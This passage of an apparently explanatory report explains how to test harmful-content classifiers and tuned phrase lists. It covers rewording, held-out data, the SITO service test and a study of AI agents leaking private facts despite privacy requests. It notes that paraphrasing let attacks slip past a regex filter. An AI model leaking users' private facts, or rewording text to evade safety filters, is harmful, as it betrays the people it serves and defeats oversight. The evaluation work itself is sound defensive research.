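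Preeti and colleagues ran a similar test with whole datasets, and their results show that a clean overlap check guarantees little. Models trained on 256 HarmBench prompts refused 99% to 100% of the 144 held-out ones. After training on about 500 AdvBench prompts instead, one version of the model refused only 3.1% of all 400 HarmBench prompts and another refused none. The researchers attribute this to the AdvBench prompts not covering the same kinds of harm. On XSTest, a collection of harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them, recall was 100% with the test prompts in the training data and 20.5% without them. A larger and more varied training set brought recall back to 100% without using any XSTest prompts, so the gap could be closed, at least for a trained model.

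### Rewording the battery

To check a reported recall score, an outsider can have one person reword every harmful case without seeing the rules. A second person, who doesn't know which versions the classifier flagged, reads each original with its rewording and checks whether the two are requests for the same thing. The outsider then runs the classifier on the pairs that passed.

A steep fall in recall after the test cases are reworded is a sign that a phrase list was tuned on them. An untuned list should keep about the same recall, as long as the new wording is about as ordinary as the old. If it caught 40% of the original cases, some of these will lose the listed phrase, but some of the missed cases will gain one. A list patched to 100% recall has no missed cases to offset the losses, and its patches fit only the old wording. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) reports one such test,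 in which a filter made of regular expressions blocked fewer attacks after paraphrasing.

The rewording could also cause the fall. A writer trying to vary the language may choose words that few real scammers would use, and any list would do worse on those. The rewording may also have changed the meaning, and readers don't always agree on whether it has. In *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), two outside readers judged whether AI-written messages still revealed a private fact after a program had removed the phrases that stated it directly. They disagreed on about one message in five. The outsider should leave disputed pairs out of the score and report how many there were.

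### Running outside text

The most informative check usually takes the most work, because it needs harmful text from people with no connection to the developers. It also needs benign text and one known positive, meaning a text that contains an exact phrase from the list. If the classifier doesn't flag the known positive, the matching program is broken and a low false-positive rate is meaningless, as it was for Maiorano's website rules, which matched nothing. Customers who can't see the list can instead use an obvious example that the vendor says the service will catch.

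*SITO* (2026) describes an outside test of a commercial text-safety service on scams, gambling harm and similar problems. The service caught 88.6% of harmful English cases and flagged 1.3% of benign ones. The benign cases are a useful model for other tests because, besides everyday messages, they included legitimate messages on the same topics, educational text, victims' accounts of past incidents, and harmful messages edited just enough to make them harmless.

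Scoring benign text also helps show whether a score responds to harm at all. The keyword harm score that Akram and colleagues used stayed between 19 and 32 for every method and setting they tried, partly because it gives points to refusals too. That range amounts to a difference of one or two keywords.

If the classifier catches the known positive but its recall on outside text is far below its battery score, tuning is a likely cause, provided the outside text is about the same kind of harm. About 50 unrelated cases are enough to reveal a large drop in recall, but not to confirm high recall. The mix of cases can also change the score a lot. In the *SITO* results across all languages, recall was 95.1% on messages from perpetrators and 63.6% on reports by third parties, so a set of mostly third-party reports would have given a low score even without tuning.

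A low recall score can come from the rule that turns a classifier's output into a decision. In the gambling cases in *SITO*, this rule missed 14.4% of the harmful messages, even though the service's risk score ranked every harmful message above every benign one. In a small control, the service also did better on text from the language model families that had written most of the test set than on text from another family. An outsider who generates test cases should therefore use more than one model, or the score may partly reflect one model's phrasing.

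### What a tuned list is good for

Developers can reasonably reply that a rule list is meant to match known cases. Scammers send the same letter to thousands of people, and an operator who has seen it once wants to block the next copy. For that purpose, adding a rule for every miss is right. A test battery on which the list scores 100% is also a sound regression test, since any new miss shows what the last edit broke. A held-out set is less suitable for this because the list may not have caught all of its cases before the edit.

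Repeated text can also make a tuned list more useful than its held-out score suggests. If a share *d* of harmful messages are copies that the list already covers, and recall on the rest is *N*, then recall in use is

*d* + (1 − *d*) × *N*.

If 60% of harmful messages are copies, all of which the list catches, and it catches 20% of those with new wording, its overall recall is 68%. A developer who makes this argument needs to measure *d* on real traffic, because it can't be estimated from the battery.

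The mistake is to report the 100% as detection of new harm. Wang and colleagues tuned a phrase list without making this mistake. They studied what happens when one AI agent summarises a conversation for another and leaves out a request to keep some fact private, such as an appointment with an immigration lawyer. To find leaks in the second agent's messages, they read all 144 messages that GPT-5-mini produced in one experiment and wrote a list of forbidden phrases and variants for each scenario. On those messages the detector caught all 50 leaks and raised no false alarms, which they describe as "precise and complete by construction" and not as a universal guarantee.

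Their next experiment, which shows why the qualification was needed, used the same scenarios with vaguer privacy requests such as "use discretion". For GPT-5-mini, the detector found 37 leaks and a manual check found 44. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, whose messages were not used to build the lists, the detector found 26 and the manual check found 38. Recall was therefore about 84% and 68%, assuming that every match was a real leak. These are good results for a phrase list, but the conditions were unusually favourable because the private facts were the same as before. Recall may have been lower for DeepSeek because the lists were built from another model's wording, but a gap of this size could also be due to chance.

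Wang and colleagues got another perfect score when they used the lists as a filter. A program deleted the listed phrases from each summary before the second agent read it, and the detector, using the same phrases, then found no leaks in 288 messages from either model. This was almost inevitable, because the second agent never saw those phrases. In a sample of 130 of these messages, both outside readers found a leak in 10. An outsider should therefore ask whether the list used to score the texts was also used to edit them.

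### Reporting the two figures separately

A reader who gets only one number can't tell a regression result from an estimate of detection. Kwon gives the word list's 29% recall on wording outside the list, and draws a practical conclusion from it: the tool suits cases where a false alarm costs more than a miss, but not cases where users need it to catch nearly everything. For the invented list of 20 rules, with invented results from a later test, a clear statement might read:

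> The list of 20 rules catches all 30 harmful requests in the regression set, but the developers wrote 18 of the rules after reading these requests, so this result shows only that the list still matches known cases. The list caught 34 of 100 held-out scam requests (95% interval 25% to 44%), each written by a different person who had not seen the rules. The developers froze the rules before this test and ran it once. The list also flagged 6 of 1,000 ordinary messages, which were chosen at random from real traffic and checked by hand (0.6%, 95% interval 0.2% to 1.3%). All the tests were in English and covered only scams.
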